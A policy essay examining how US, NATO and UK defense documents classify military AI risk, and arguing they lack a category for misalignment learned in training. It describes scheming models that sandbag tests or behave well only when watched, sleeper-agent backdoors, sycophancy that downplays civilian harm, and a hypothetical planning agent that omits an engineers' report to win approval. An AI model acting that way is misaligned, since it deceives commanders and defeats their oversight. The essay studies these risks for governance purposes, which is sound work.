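# Why defense establishments' AI risk categories leave out misalignment of their own systems

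## Misalignment, loss of control and the military use of general-purpose AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sift intelligence, pick targets, plan supply and write reports, and many defense ministries have published strategies or directives on the risks. These documents deal mainly with three risks: adversary use, which covers what enemies do with AI or do to one's own AI systems; unreliability, the failure of a system to perform as required under given conditions; and escalation, the danger that AI causes a crisis or war to start, spread or intensify. AI safety researchers also worry that a system may work well and still pursue an aim its operators did not give it, which they call misalignment. Defense documents seldom name misalignment as a risk of a ministry's own systems, and specialists disagree about whether the omission matters.

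The issue has become practical because the kind of AI in military service has changed. For years most military AI was narrow. A program that recognized vehicles in drone footage, for example, did nothing else. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks without being built separately for each one. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that narrow systems stay fixed while the newer models change constantly, so a military can no longer test a system once and field it for good. A general-purpose model becomes an agent when it is given software tools, such as a database search, a mapping program or a mail account, and works through a task of many steps with limited human input at each one.

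### How far the models are in use

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and other data for US commanders and speeds up targeting. During Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in early 2026, Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude inside Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Pentagon officials said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

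It is hard to tell how much of this the language model did. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries BBC reporting, describes Claude's job in Maven as analyzing intelligence data, which sounds more modest than generating targets. In June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared under oath that xAI's model Grok was also used within Maven, and cited 2,000 munitions deployed against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Terra Daily's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story, credits those strikes to Maven, while Fields's *Pentagon AI chief* (2026), in The Hill, credits them to Grok itself. So the numbers measure Maven's activity but don't show how much the model contributed. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon moved Claude's work to other suppliers, and by September Maven's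 users had ChatGPT and Grok instead, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for everyday staff work. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about 500,000 of them heavily. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week. By either count, more than half the workforce has tried it.

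Agents are harder to count. A senior official said in the spring that staff had built 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil. But a different official told Vincent in September, "I can't build agents" on government systems, and complained that users can't connect other software to the portal. Perhaps many of the 100,000 are closer to saved instructions for a chatbot than to agents as defined above.

These uses overlap in planning. Edwards reported in *Cameron Stanley* (2026) that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting. Stanley's sworn statement lists planning workflows, report writing and supply forecasts among Grok's functions.

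### Misalignment and scheming

A system is misaligned when its learned aims or dispositions differ from what its operators intend, so that it can competently pursue the wrong end. Here, a system has an "aim" if its behavior keeps tending toward the same result as circumstances change, which implies nothing about consciousness. These tendencies come from training, in which developers adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure. The model ends up with whatever tendencies happened to score well, rather than ones developers wrote into it directly.

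*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on software that recommends targets and courses of action, describes how misalignment could appear in a military headquarters. Trainers might reward a slightly wrong measure, teaching the system to put easily confirmed, low-value targets ahead of important ones (specification gaming). A system rewarded for plans that follow existing doctrine might do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly (goal misgeneralization). A system might also tell officers what they want to hear, for example by playing down civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission (sycophancy). These military examples are extrapolated from failures seen in experiments with leading models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim only that they are plausible.

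In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for such behavior, note that a model's developer and its user may want different things. A model that faithfully follows its developer's rule to safeguard privacy may refuse to do intelligence work for a government. Because the definition above judges alignment by the operator's intent, that model is misaligned in military service even though it behaves exactly as its developer intended.

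A model is scheming when it hides its misalignment from the people who test or supervise it. It might deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill, or behave well only when it seems that someone is watching. Pistillo and Stix thought in 2025 that scheming in the models of the time might pose no imminent danger, but they were concerned about more capable models in more autonomous roles. Scheming is a problem for a military because a good test result is no longer good evidence that a model is safe.

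### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Misalignment is one possible cause, but a misaligned system remains under control if its operators watch it closely and can switch it off. Operators can also lose control of a system through a malfunction.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and sorted the scenarios they found by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They distinguish three degrees:

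- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can still contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the standard example.

The threshold that marks off deviations is one that US agencies use for national-level events, about $1.4 billion in economic losses, adjusted for inflation. Of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the literature, only 12 were concrete enough for their economic losses to be estimated, and the lowest estimate was $30 billion. The low end of the chart is therefore empty, although the first military cases would presumably fall there. Economic loss is also a poor measure of harm in war, because a strike on the wrong building costs far less than $1.4 billion and can still kill dozens of people or widen a conflict.

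Official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the failure must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a survey by a large group of experts, also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues observe that a model that cheats on a test arguably already meets the EU definition, while it seems implausible that any system now on the market meets the stricter one. The EU definition is more useful to a commander, who needs to know about the problem while it can still be reversed.

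Defense documents also use "loss of control" in older senses. In Pentagon publications it can mean that an enemy has seized an autonomous or nuclear weapon, that someone has lost or stolen information, or that a pilot has had a mishap in air combat. A search for the phrase will therefore return some results unrelated to a model's own dispositions.

### A plan with a missing assessment

Suppose the headquarters of an army division asks an agent for a three-day plan that matches targets to weapons and schedules ammunition convoys. This goes slightly beyond what Pentagon officials have described. The agent can search the intelligence files, stock records and engineers' reports. The engineers have reported that a bridge on the main supply route cannot carry loaded trucks, which means the ammunition for the second day's strikes will arrive a day late. The agent drafts a clear, well-argued plan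 that omits the engineers' assessment. A busy staff approves it, and the artillery has no ammunition for the second day's strikes.

A ministry that wants to prevent this omission has several instruments. Doctrine is the official set of principles by which armed forces organize, command and fight. Test and evaluation is the formal process of checking that equipment works and is fit to field. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave before it enters service. Procurement means choosing, contracting for and buying equipment and services, including models that a supplier (the company that builds or hosts them) runs on the ministry's behalf. Which instrument helps depends on why the misalignment assessment is missing, and the same omission could have five different causes.

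| Source of harm | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | An intruder marked the engineers' report as out of date, and the agent's search skipped it | Secure the data; check where each record came from and who changed it |
| Supplier | The company changed the model's standing instructions to favor shorter plans and did not tell the headquarters | Contract terms on notice of changes, fixed versions and the right to retest |
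| Operator | An officer told the agent to leave out anything that might delay approval | Logs, training, and a named person who answers for the plan |
| Ordinary error | The files were too long for the model to handle at once, and the report dropped out | More testing, better search software, a check that every report has been read |
| Learned disposition | In training, plans without bad news won approval more often, and the model learned to write such plans | Change what training rewards; test cases where candor costs approval; limit what the agent may do alone |

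The learned disposition is the least intuitive of these, because nobody in the story wants it. A little arithmetic with invented numbers shows how it could arise. Say that reviewers in training approve 60 percent of plans that report a serious problem and 80 percent of plans that report none, and that they reject any plan in which they catch an omission. If they catch omissions with probability *c*, a plan that hides the problem wins approval with probability 0.8 × (1 − *c*), against 0.6 for the candid plan. Hiding the problem pays whenever *c* is below 0.25. Reviewers who catch one omission in five would be training the model to leave bad news out, with every intention of rewarding good staff work. (Real training combines many signals, some of which would push the other way.)

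Nobody could tell from a single plan whether a model left out bad news through ordinary error or a disposition to win approval. Over many plans, a model making ordinary errors should omit good news about as often as bad news of the same length and format, while one disposed to win approval should omit bad news more often. This comparison could still miss a scheming model, which might show no such pattern in anything it could recognize as a test.

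A remedy for one source of failure may not help with another. Suppose a second copy of the model checks the first. If each copy independently overlooks the report in 5 percent of cases, both overlook it in only 0.25 percent, though the true gain is smaller because copies of one model share many of their errors. If both have learned that bad news loses approval, the second copy adds almost nothing. Replacing the supplier ends the trouble with unannounced changes, but the new supplier's model may have learned to avoid bad news from the same kind of reviewer. Tighter network security does not change that disposition either.

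Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lets the bad plan through in all five histories, whatever made it bad. Better-trained reviewers would therefore help somewhat in every case, except perhaps where the reviewer is the officer who asked for the omission.

The sources can also overlap. Pistillo and Stix distinguish accidental misalignment from the deliberate kind, in which an enemy or an insider poisons a model so that it acquires a bad disposition. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in testing but act against their operators when a particular trigger appears. Because such a case begins with an enemy, a ministry that thinks only about enemies might well guard against it. But expelling the intruder does not repair the model, and the ministry would have no reason to look for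 a bad disposition that arose in ordinary training.

The categories in an official list of AI risks reflect where its writers expect harm to come from. Data poisoning comes from the enemy, and supply chain risks come from suppliers. Rules on responsible use address harm from operators, and reliability standards address ordinary error. A list can include all four and still give an officer no category for a plan that a highly capable model wrote a certain way because such plans get approved, when no one had tampered with the model or misused it.

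## How American defense documents classify AI risk

The division's bad plan had five possible causes: an enemy, a supplier, an operator, ordinary error, or a disposition the model learned in training. None of the main American documents on military AI has a separate category for the learned disposition. Several contain a phrase broad enough to include it, but whether they cover it depends largely on how officials read that phrase.

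### The 2020 ethical principles

On February 21, 2020, the Secretary of Defense adopted five principles requiring the Pentagon's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, reprints them in full.

Of the Pentagon's AI principles, "Governable" comes closest to covering misalignment. It commits the department to building AI that fulfills its intended functions, to detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and to keeping the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That wording applies whatever the cause of the behavior, so an officer could cite it to switch off a misaligned model, such as one that had learned to hide bad news, as well as one that had a bug or that an enemy had poisoned.

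The difficulty is the word "demonstrate", because the division's agent never visibly did anything wrong. When the ammunition came late, most people would probably have blamed the bridge. The principle lets people turn a system off, but they need some other way of learning when to do so.

Under the "reliable" principle, each AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the Pentagon tests it within those uses. This suits a program that recognizes vehicles in drone footage much better than it suits GenAI.mil, which people use for all kinds of staff work. A disposition that appears in only some kinds of work could easily fall outside the defined and tested uses.

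The "equitable" principle commits the Pentagon to minimizing "unintended bias", which is often a tendency that a system picked up in training without anyone choosing it. The drafters presumably had unfairness to people in mind, rather than a bias toward plans that please the staff. Still, the Pentagon has accepted since 2020 that a system can have tendencies its builders didn't want.

### What counts as a failure under Directive 3000.09

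The directive governs weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and some less autonomous ones. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original in November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The current edition dates from January 2023. Three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The main exceptions are for certain defensive and non-lethal uses.

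The glossary of the directive defines a failure as a loss or degradation of intended functionality, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". It then names twelve causes, which sort fairly neatly by source:

- **Enemy:** cyber-attacks, infiltration into the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys, and other countermeasures or actions.
- **Operator:** human error and faulty human-machine interaction.
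- **Ordinary error:** malfunctions, degraded communications and software coding errors.
- **Circumstance:** unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

Half of the causes listed in the glossary involve an enemy, and suppliers appear only as a means for the enemy to gain access. The listed cause closest to a learned disposition is a coding error, but the resemblance is weak, because a model can learn to leave out bad news without any errors in its code. The list is explicitly incomplete, so a disposition could count as an unlisted cause.

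But the definition fits this case awkwardly. The division's agent had lost no functionality. It was able to write a candid plan but tended not to. The phrase "as intended or designed" also equates intention with design. The two mostly match in hand-written software, but a trained model can do exactly what its training rewarded and still not do what anyone intended. A lawyer could stretch the definition to cover this case, but a tester who took it at face value would look for breakdowns.

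The directive also defines minimizing failures narrowly, as reducing "unintended engagements" to an acceptable level. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit, so the term does not cover guns that stop firing because a plan left something out.

Other passages better support the view that existing rules already cover misalignment. Testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", whatever its cause. Before a system is fielded, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. A weapon must also complete its engagements in a way consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, and otherwise break off or get more input from the operator. This last rule comes close to requiring alignment, but it works only if something in the system detects a departure from what the commander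 wanted. A system that had learned a slightly different aim might not detect one.

The more serious limit is the directive's scope, which excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Any weapon incorporating AI must pass tests showing that the AI is robust, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in reporting that the directive doesn't cover the use or testing of AI at all. But NOTUS is right about an agent that drafts plans in a headquarters, so the Pentagon's most careful language about emergent behavior does not apply to the software in the division's story.

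### Two guides for practitioners

For AI outside weapons, officers mostly have guidance rather than binding rules. The Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* is voluntary, and its questions are not criteria for approving or rejecting a system. It takes seven qualities from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency: AI should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, explainable, protective of privacy, fair, and accountable. It sorts risks under six headings: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability.

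The guide lists poor performance by contractors among supply chain risks and covers operators under human-machine interaction. Its technological heading covers a capability that is "inoperable, compromised or operating incorrectly". An inoperable system has broken down and a compromised one has usually been attacked, so a misaligned model would have to count as operating incorrectly. That is reasonable, but the same words cover a spreadsheet error, and they give the person filling in the form no reason to think of a model that competently pursues the wrong goal.

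The guide's arithmetic causes further trouble. For each risk, assessors combine a probability with a consequence to get a score. In one worked example, an extreme event falls from 12 to 4 when mitigation makes it "very unlikely" instead of "likely". "Very unlikely" covers anything up to about 20 percent. The guide also gives a sample rule for acceptance, under which every risk must score below 6. An extreme consequence with nearly a one-in-five chance would pass that part of the rule. (The sample rule also demands zero risk of human harm, a condition hardly any combat system could meet.)

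When one AI system relies on another, assessors using the guide add a share of the other system's risk to the dependent system's total. If the other system has a social risk total of 7 and a 30 percent influence on the dependent system, the dependent system's total rises by 2.1. This method accounts for errors that pass from one system to the next, but it would miss a disposition shared by two copies of one model, because that disposition comes from their training.

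The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) focuses more clearly on adversaries. It helps security staff adapt the Pentagon's standard cyber protections to AI, and it covers every AI system that the Pentagon operates or that a contractor operates on its behalf. Its goals are the traditional ones of information security: confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping it accessible). Many of the threats it covers come from ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems that the nonprofit MITRE maintains.

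The guide does acknowledge that a model may learn the wrong thing, warning that models may make misinformed choices or give biased outputs if staff fail to protect training data. It thus treats a bad disposition as the result of poor security. It explicitly leaves standards for how well a system should perform to other documents, chiefly the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit. The toolkit's website also hosts the Guide on Risk, so a security officer concerned that an untampered model has bad habits can follow the reference to a voluntary form with a box for "operating incorrectly".

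### Memorandum 11

The most important recent text is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role, and it sets the goals of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It replaced the White House's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI*, whose full title refers to fostering the "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" of AI. The word "safety" does not appear in the new memorandum, but the text uses other terms for some of the same concerns.

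Under the assurance goal, every AI technology that the agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines the four terms as follows:

- Reliability is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances "outside intended operating conditions".
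- Steerability means being able to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues whatever objectives it is given.
- Controllability means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when necessary.

The next sentence of the assurance clause requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The sentence lists companies before adversaries because of a dispute that had begun only months earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company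 a supply-chain risk. Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) presents the memorandum as a response to that episode.

The clause deals directly with one version of the division's story, in which the supplier changed the model's standing instructions without telling anyone. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless they grant a temporary waiver. It has no comparable procedure for a model that repeatedly acts against its users' intentions. A supplier that found a dangerous disposition in a fielded model would need the government's approval before releasing a fix. This requirement may well be wise, provided someone in the government can judge the supplier's warning.

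The definition of "AI incident response" reflects the same view of harm. It covers preparing for, detecting, analyzing, fixing and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage of AI systems", with technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks as examples. An agent that has left out bad news since its first day in service has not degraded, because its performance was never better. It has not lost data in the usual sense either, because the engineers' report is still in the files.

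Read broadly, the word "intentional" could cover scheming, since a model that deliberately does badly on a test of a dangerous skill is degrading its own performance. The drafters probably did not mean this, because their one example of deliberate harm is an attack. The public text defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term. The memorandum promised a classified annex, which may use it.

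### Whether "steerability" admits misalignment

The definition of steerability is the best evidence that the White House has considered misalignment. It covers the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward a given set of objectives, which nobody would need if a system could not end up pursuing others. On this reading, a misaligned model is one that its operators have failed to steer. The term is important enough that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum includes "steerable" in a one-sentence summary of the policy.

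There is reason to doubt, however, that the term "steerability" does much in practice. It describes people's ability to change a system rather than the system's present condition. A model might respond well to retraining and still have a bad disposition today because nobody has noticed it and corrected it.

The definition also doesn't specify whose objectives count or what might compete with them. After the dispute with Anthropic, an official would naturally think of a supplier's rules, which may lead a model to refuse a lawful order. Pistillo and Stix count such a refusal as misalignment from the government's perspective, so steerability plausibly covers one important kind of misalignment. An agency can address that kind by negotiating with the company or changing suppliers. But a disposition that neither the company nor the agency wanted is harder to spot, and the agency has no one to negotiate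 with about it.

The gap matters most in testing. Memorandum 11 requires testing and other measures to assure the "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability" of AI systems. The same clause makes steerability and controllability mandatory but leaves them off this list. Under the public text, a program manager therefore has to deliver a steerable model but has no stated duty to test whether it is steerable. The memorandum does tell agencies to prioritize research on both properties. It also gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard testing methods, which could fill the gap.

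The definition of steerability therefore covers misalignment, and an official who wanted to act on misalignment could cite it, but it does not require anyone to check for it. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and an executive order of the same week as a turn toward a more custodial policy. That seems right about suppliers, over whom the government took considerably more control, but less clearly so about the models, which the memorandum directs agencies to make broadly available "without delay". The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 used the word "alignment", but only to rank imperfect alignment as a smaller danger than moving too slowly.

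### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

Memorandum 11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. By early December the Pentagon had not published a new edition. On November 30 the officials setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command issued a schedule that runs to October 2027, but the milestones Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* do not include a revised directive. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it. If so, Congress should know, because a fiscal 2024 law requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*.

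The order says the update should ensure the adoption of "AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The target is again more likely the supplier than the system, because the memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of people, and the recent dispute was over whether a company could limit what commanders did with its model. Taken literally, though, the phrase puts the obligation on the system itself, and a model that quietly shapes a plan to win approval would violate it.

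Public debate about the revision has mostly concerned scope and definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* objects that people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic" interchangeably, and calls for tighter definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system and should be regulated as one. Some members of Congress also want rules for planning and targeting software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

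In a letter, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from an AI system's targeting recommendations. That question covers bad recommendations whatever their cause. He then asked whether adversaries might exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US access to foreign bases.

The directive's scope probably matters more for misalignment than any new definition would. If the Pentagon extended the directive to targeting software, the existing duty to analyze emergent behavior would cover the general-purpose models inside Maven, even if the directive never mentioned misalignment. An agent that only schedules convoys might still fall outside the directive.

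### The steering committee on future AI

Congress has come closer than the Pentagon to naming loss of control. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defense act, ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior leaders by April 1, 2026. The deputy defense secretary leads it together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its job is to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence. The section does not define that term, which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

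Two of the committee's six responsibilities are entirely about adversaries. One is to assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any attempt to build artificial general intelligence, and the other is to analyze the threat from their use of it and develop "counter-artificial intelligence strategies" in response.

Human override appears under another of the committee's responsibilities, a strategy for adopting and governing advanced AI. One of the strategy's four parts is an assessment of effects on commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" through technical, policy or other controls. The committee must prepare defenses against an enemy's AI, but for the Pentagon's own AI it need only assess how the ability to override affects commanders. The section gives no reason why someone might have to override a system, such as a malfunction or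 a model pursuing the wrong aim. Another part of the strategy calls for guardrails to preserve human decision making and prevent "misuse", which is harm from operators.

The committee's first responsibility is a policy for evaluating, governing and reducing the risks of very advanced systems. That is broad enough to include misalignment if the members want it to, so it would be unfair to say the mandate omits it. Other parts of the act are narrower. Section 1513, on security requirements for AI contractors, lists insider threats, data poisoning and tampering by adversaries, all of which are threats that come from people. Section 1533 orders a standard framework for assessing the models in use.

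As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had created the committee or that it had met. They point out that the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and they calculated that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans for the committee and suggested that it focus on competition with China. The unclassified part of the report must be made public.

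### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

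By mid-October the Super Intelligence Force had begun work with a 120-day deadline, which should fall around February 2027. It told AI companies to report incidents and rogue behavior by their systems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The term "rogue behavior" is the closest any of these American initiatives comes to naming a learned disposition as a source of harm.

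That instruction applies to the companies that build the models, not to an officer who comes to suspect the division's agent. The supplier might be unable to see what its model did on a classified network, so an incident inside the Pentagon could go unreported even though the rule is meant for exactly that kind of behavior. The force could easily close this gap, since one of its two leaders oversees the intelligence agencies, which use such models themselves.

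### The documents compared

In the table, "named" means a document identifies the source of harm, "ambiguous" means it contains a phrase that could cover the source, and "silent" means it does neither.

| Document | Enemy | Supplier | Operator | Ordinary error | Learned disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles (2020) | Ambiguous: "security" is one object of testing | Silent | Named: staff must use judgment and care | Named: testing for safety and effectiveness | Ambiguous: "unintended behavior", "unintended bias" |
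| Directive 3000.09 (2023), weapons only | Named: six of twelve causes of failure | Ambiguous: appears only as an enemy's way in | Named: human error | Named: malfunctions, coding errors | Ambiguous: "unanticipated emergent behavior" |
| Guide on Risk, voluntary | Named: "compromised" systems | Named: poor contractor performance | Named: human-machine interaction | Named: "inoperable" systems | Ambiguous: "operating incorrectly" |
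| Cybersecurity tailoring guide (2025) | Named: its main subject | Ambiguous: supply chain security, mostly in companion guidance | Ambiguous: unauthorized access | Left to other documents | Left to other documents, unless poor data security is the cause |
| Section 1535 (2025) | Named: two of six responsibilities | Silent | Named: "misuse" | Ambiguous: "risk mitigation", human override | Ambiguous: "risk mitigation", human override |
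| Memorandum 11 (2026) | Named: "adversary" | Named: "commercial entity" | Named: commanders answer for lawful use | Named: "technical malfunctions" | Ambiguous: "steerability" |

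## How NATO, other defense ministries and international conferences classify AI risk

Two international texts on military AI name a loss of control as a risk: a UN report of 2025 and the declaration from a 2026 summit in Spain. Neither defines it. NATO's strategies don't use the phrase, and neither do the British Ministry of Defence's rules, although those rules ask more pointed questions about what a model learned in training than any of the American documents do. (The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so in Europe the texts that matter come from NATO and national ministries.)

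These texts can be tested in the same way as the Pentagon's, by checking whether they cover each possible cause of the division's bad plan: the enemy, the supplier, the operator, ordinary error, or a disposition the system learned. It also matters whether a text is about weapons, decisions to use force, or AI in general, because "control" means something different in each case.

### NATO's two strategies

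NATO's first AI strategy, in 2021, committed its members to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Several follow the Pentagon's 2020 principles almost word for word. Governability, for instance, again means that people can disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behaviour". NATO applies its principles to "all types of AI applications", so they cover weapons as well as agents that write plans in a headquarters. The governability principle has the same weakness as the American version, because someone must notice the behavior before they can stop it.

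NATO was more specific about bias than the Pentagon. The aim stated in its strategy is to minimize biases against "individual traits, such as gender, ethnicity or personal attributes". This wording hardly covers a system's bias toward plans that win approval, and it makes it more likely that the American drafters were also thinking of unfairness to people.

The 2021 strategy discusses enemies under the heading "Minimising Interference in Allied AI". It predicts that state and non-state actors will try to exploit "defects or limitations" in allied systems, so defects matter in this section because an enemy might use them. It also warns that hostile actors may spread public distrust of military AI, which the allies would counter partly with strategic communications. That could later cause problems, because a true report that an allied model had misled its own users might look like a hostile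 campaign.

On July 10, 2024, NATO (2024) released a revised strategy that took account of generative AI. NATO distinguishes narrow AI from "frontier or foundation AI models", which it describes as multi-purpose and able to perform complex tasks, and says that their risks differ but does not explain how. The revision also keeps the six principles, including the 2021 requirement for "explicit, well-defined use cases", which fits general-purpose models as poorly as the Pentagon's version does.

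The revision contains one strong sentence: "Safety concerns arising from emerging AI technologies are significant, particularly for military use." It appears under a heading about adversarial interference and the adversarial use of AI, followed by a proposal that NATO influence international norms and a paragraph about disinformation and elections. Perhaps the drafters wanted to mention safety and put it where the outline already had a section on danger. It would have fit better in an earlier section, which calls for test facilities that can determine whether people can use an application safely. That section also calls for NATO to learn more about "public and private AI safety bodies". Some of those bodies test models for misalignment, so NATO's testers may learn about it from them before it appears in a strategy.

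Both strategies discuss the enemy in the most detail. They cover operators and ordinary error through their principles on responsibility and reliability. The 2021 text does not mention suppliers as a source of harm, and the 2024 text refers to them only in a remark about "technical and governance issues" when militaries adopt civilian products.

Suppliers have since become a main subject of debate. The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* (2026) reports that participants at NATO Edge, a three-day conference in Izmir in November 2026, discussed dependence on private firms, with SpaceX's satellite networks as a major example. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, argues that European allies need to be able to use advanced models in defense without the United States.

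Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, imagines two allies that share an autonomous weapon system but have different national thresholds for permitting a lethal action, and asks whose threshold governs. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field the system. This would resolve a real legal confusion, but Oktenli assumes that the system will follow the threshold it reads, which a misaligned system might not do. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, comes closer to addressing misalignment, arguing that frontier systems are "beginning to test the limits of human oversight" while the companies that build them keep much of the power to define the risks.

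### Britain's rules on dependable AI

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is a UK Ministry of Defence directive, and the ministry's staff have to follow whatever it marks with the word "must". It covers much more than the American directive on autonomous weapons. Its examples include language models in human resources software, tools that develop courses of action, and logistics planning. The division's agent developed courses of action and planned logistics, so a British division would have had to apply the rules to it.

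The directive exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the material they produce poses low risk, so the exemption depends on how people use the tool. If a staff officer starts using Copilot to draft convoy schedules, the directive arguably applies again, possibly without anyone noticing.

JSP 936 addresses four of the five sources of harm. It requires security analyses that cover data poisoning and misleading inputs, and it has a chapter on suppliers. It also requires training for operators and an analysis of how each system might fail. It warns that "credibly incorrect outputs" from language models may mislead people into poor decisions, and that errors in digital systems can be subtler than errors in robots because the output usually isn't physical. That describes the division's plan fairly well, except that the plan's fault was an omission, and it need not have contained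 any false statements.

JSP 936 comes closest to addressing misalignment in a paragraph on software requirements. In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfills it. With machine learning they often can't, because the behavior comes from training. In such cases JSP 936 requires the team to demonstrate that "the combination of the training algorithm and data requirements" meets the intent of the original requirement. The team must therefore show that training produced the behavior the ministry wanted. A system that had learned to leave out bad news would fail this test, even if the software never malfunctioned.

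Two other recommendations would also help. The first says teams should justify and document the performance measures they use to optimize a design. In the division's story the measure was approval by reviewers, and an engineer who had to defend that choice in writing might well have asked what reviewers tend to approve. The second says that where AI gives advice, the team should identify other sources of the same information. A planning staff with direct access to the engineers' reports would have learned about the bridge.

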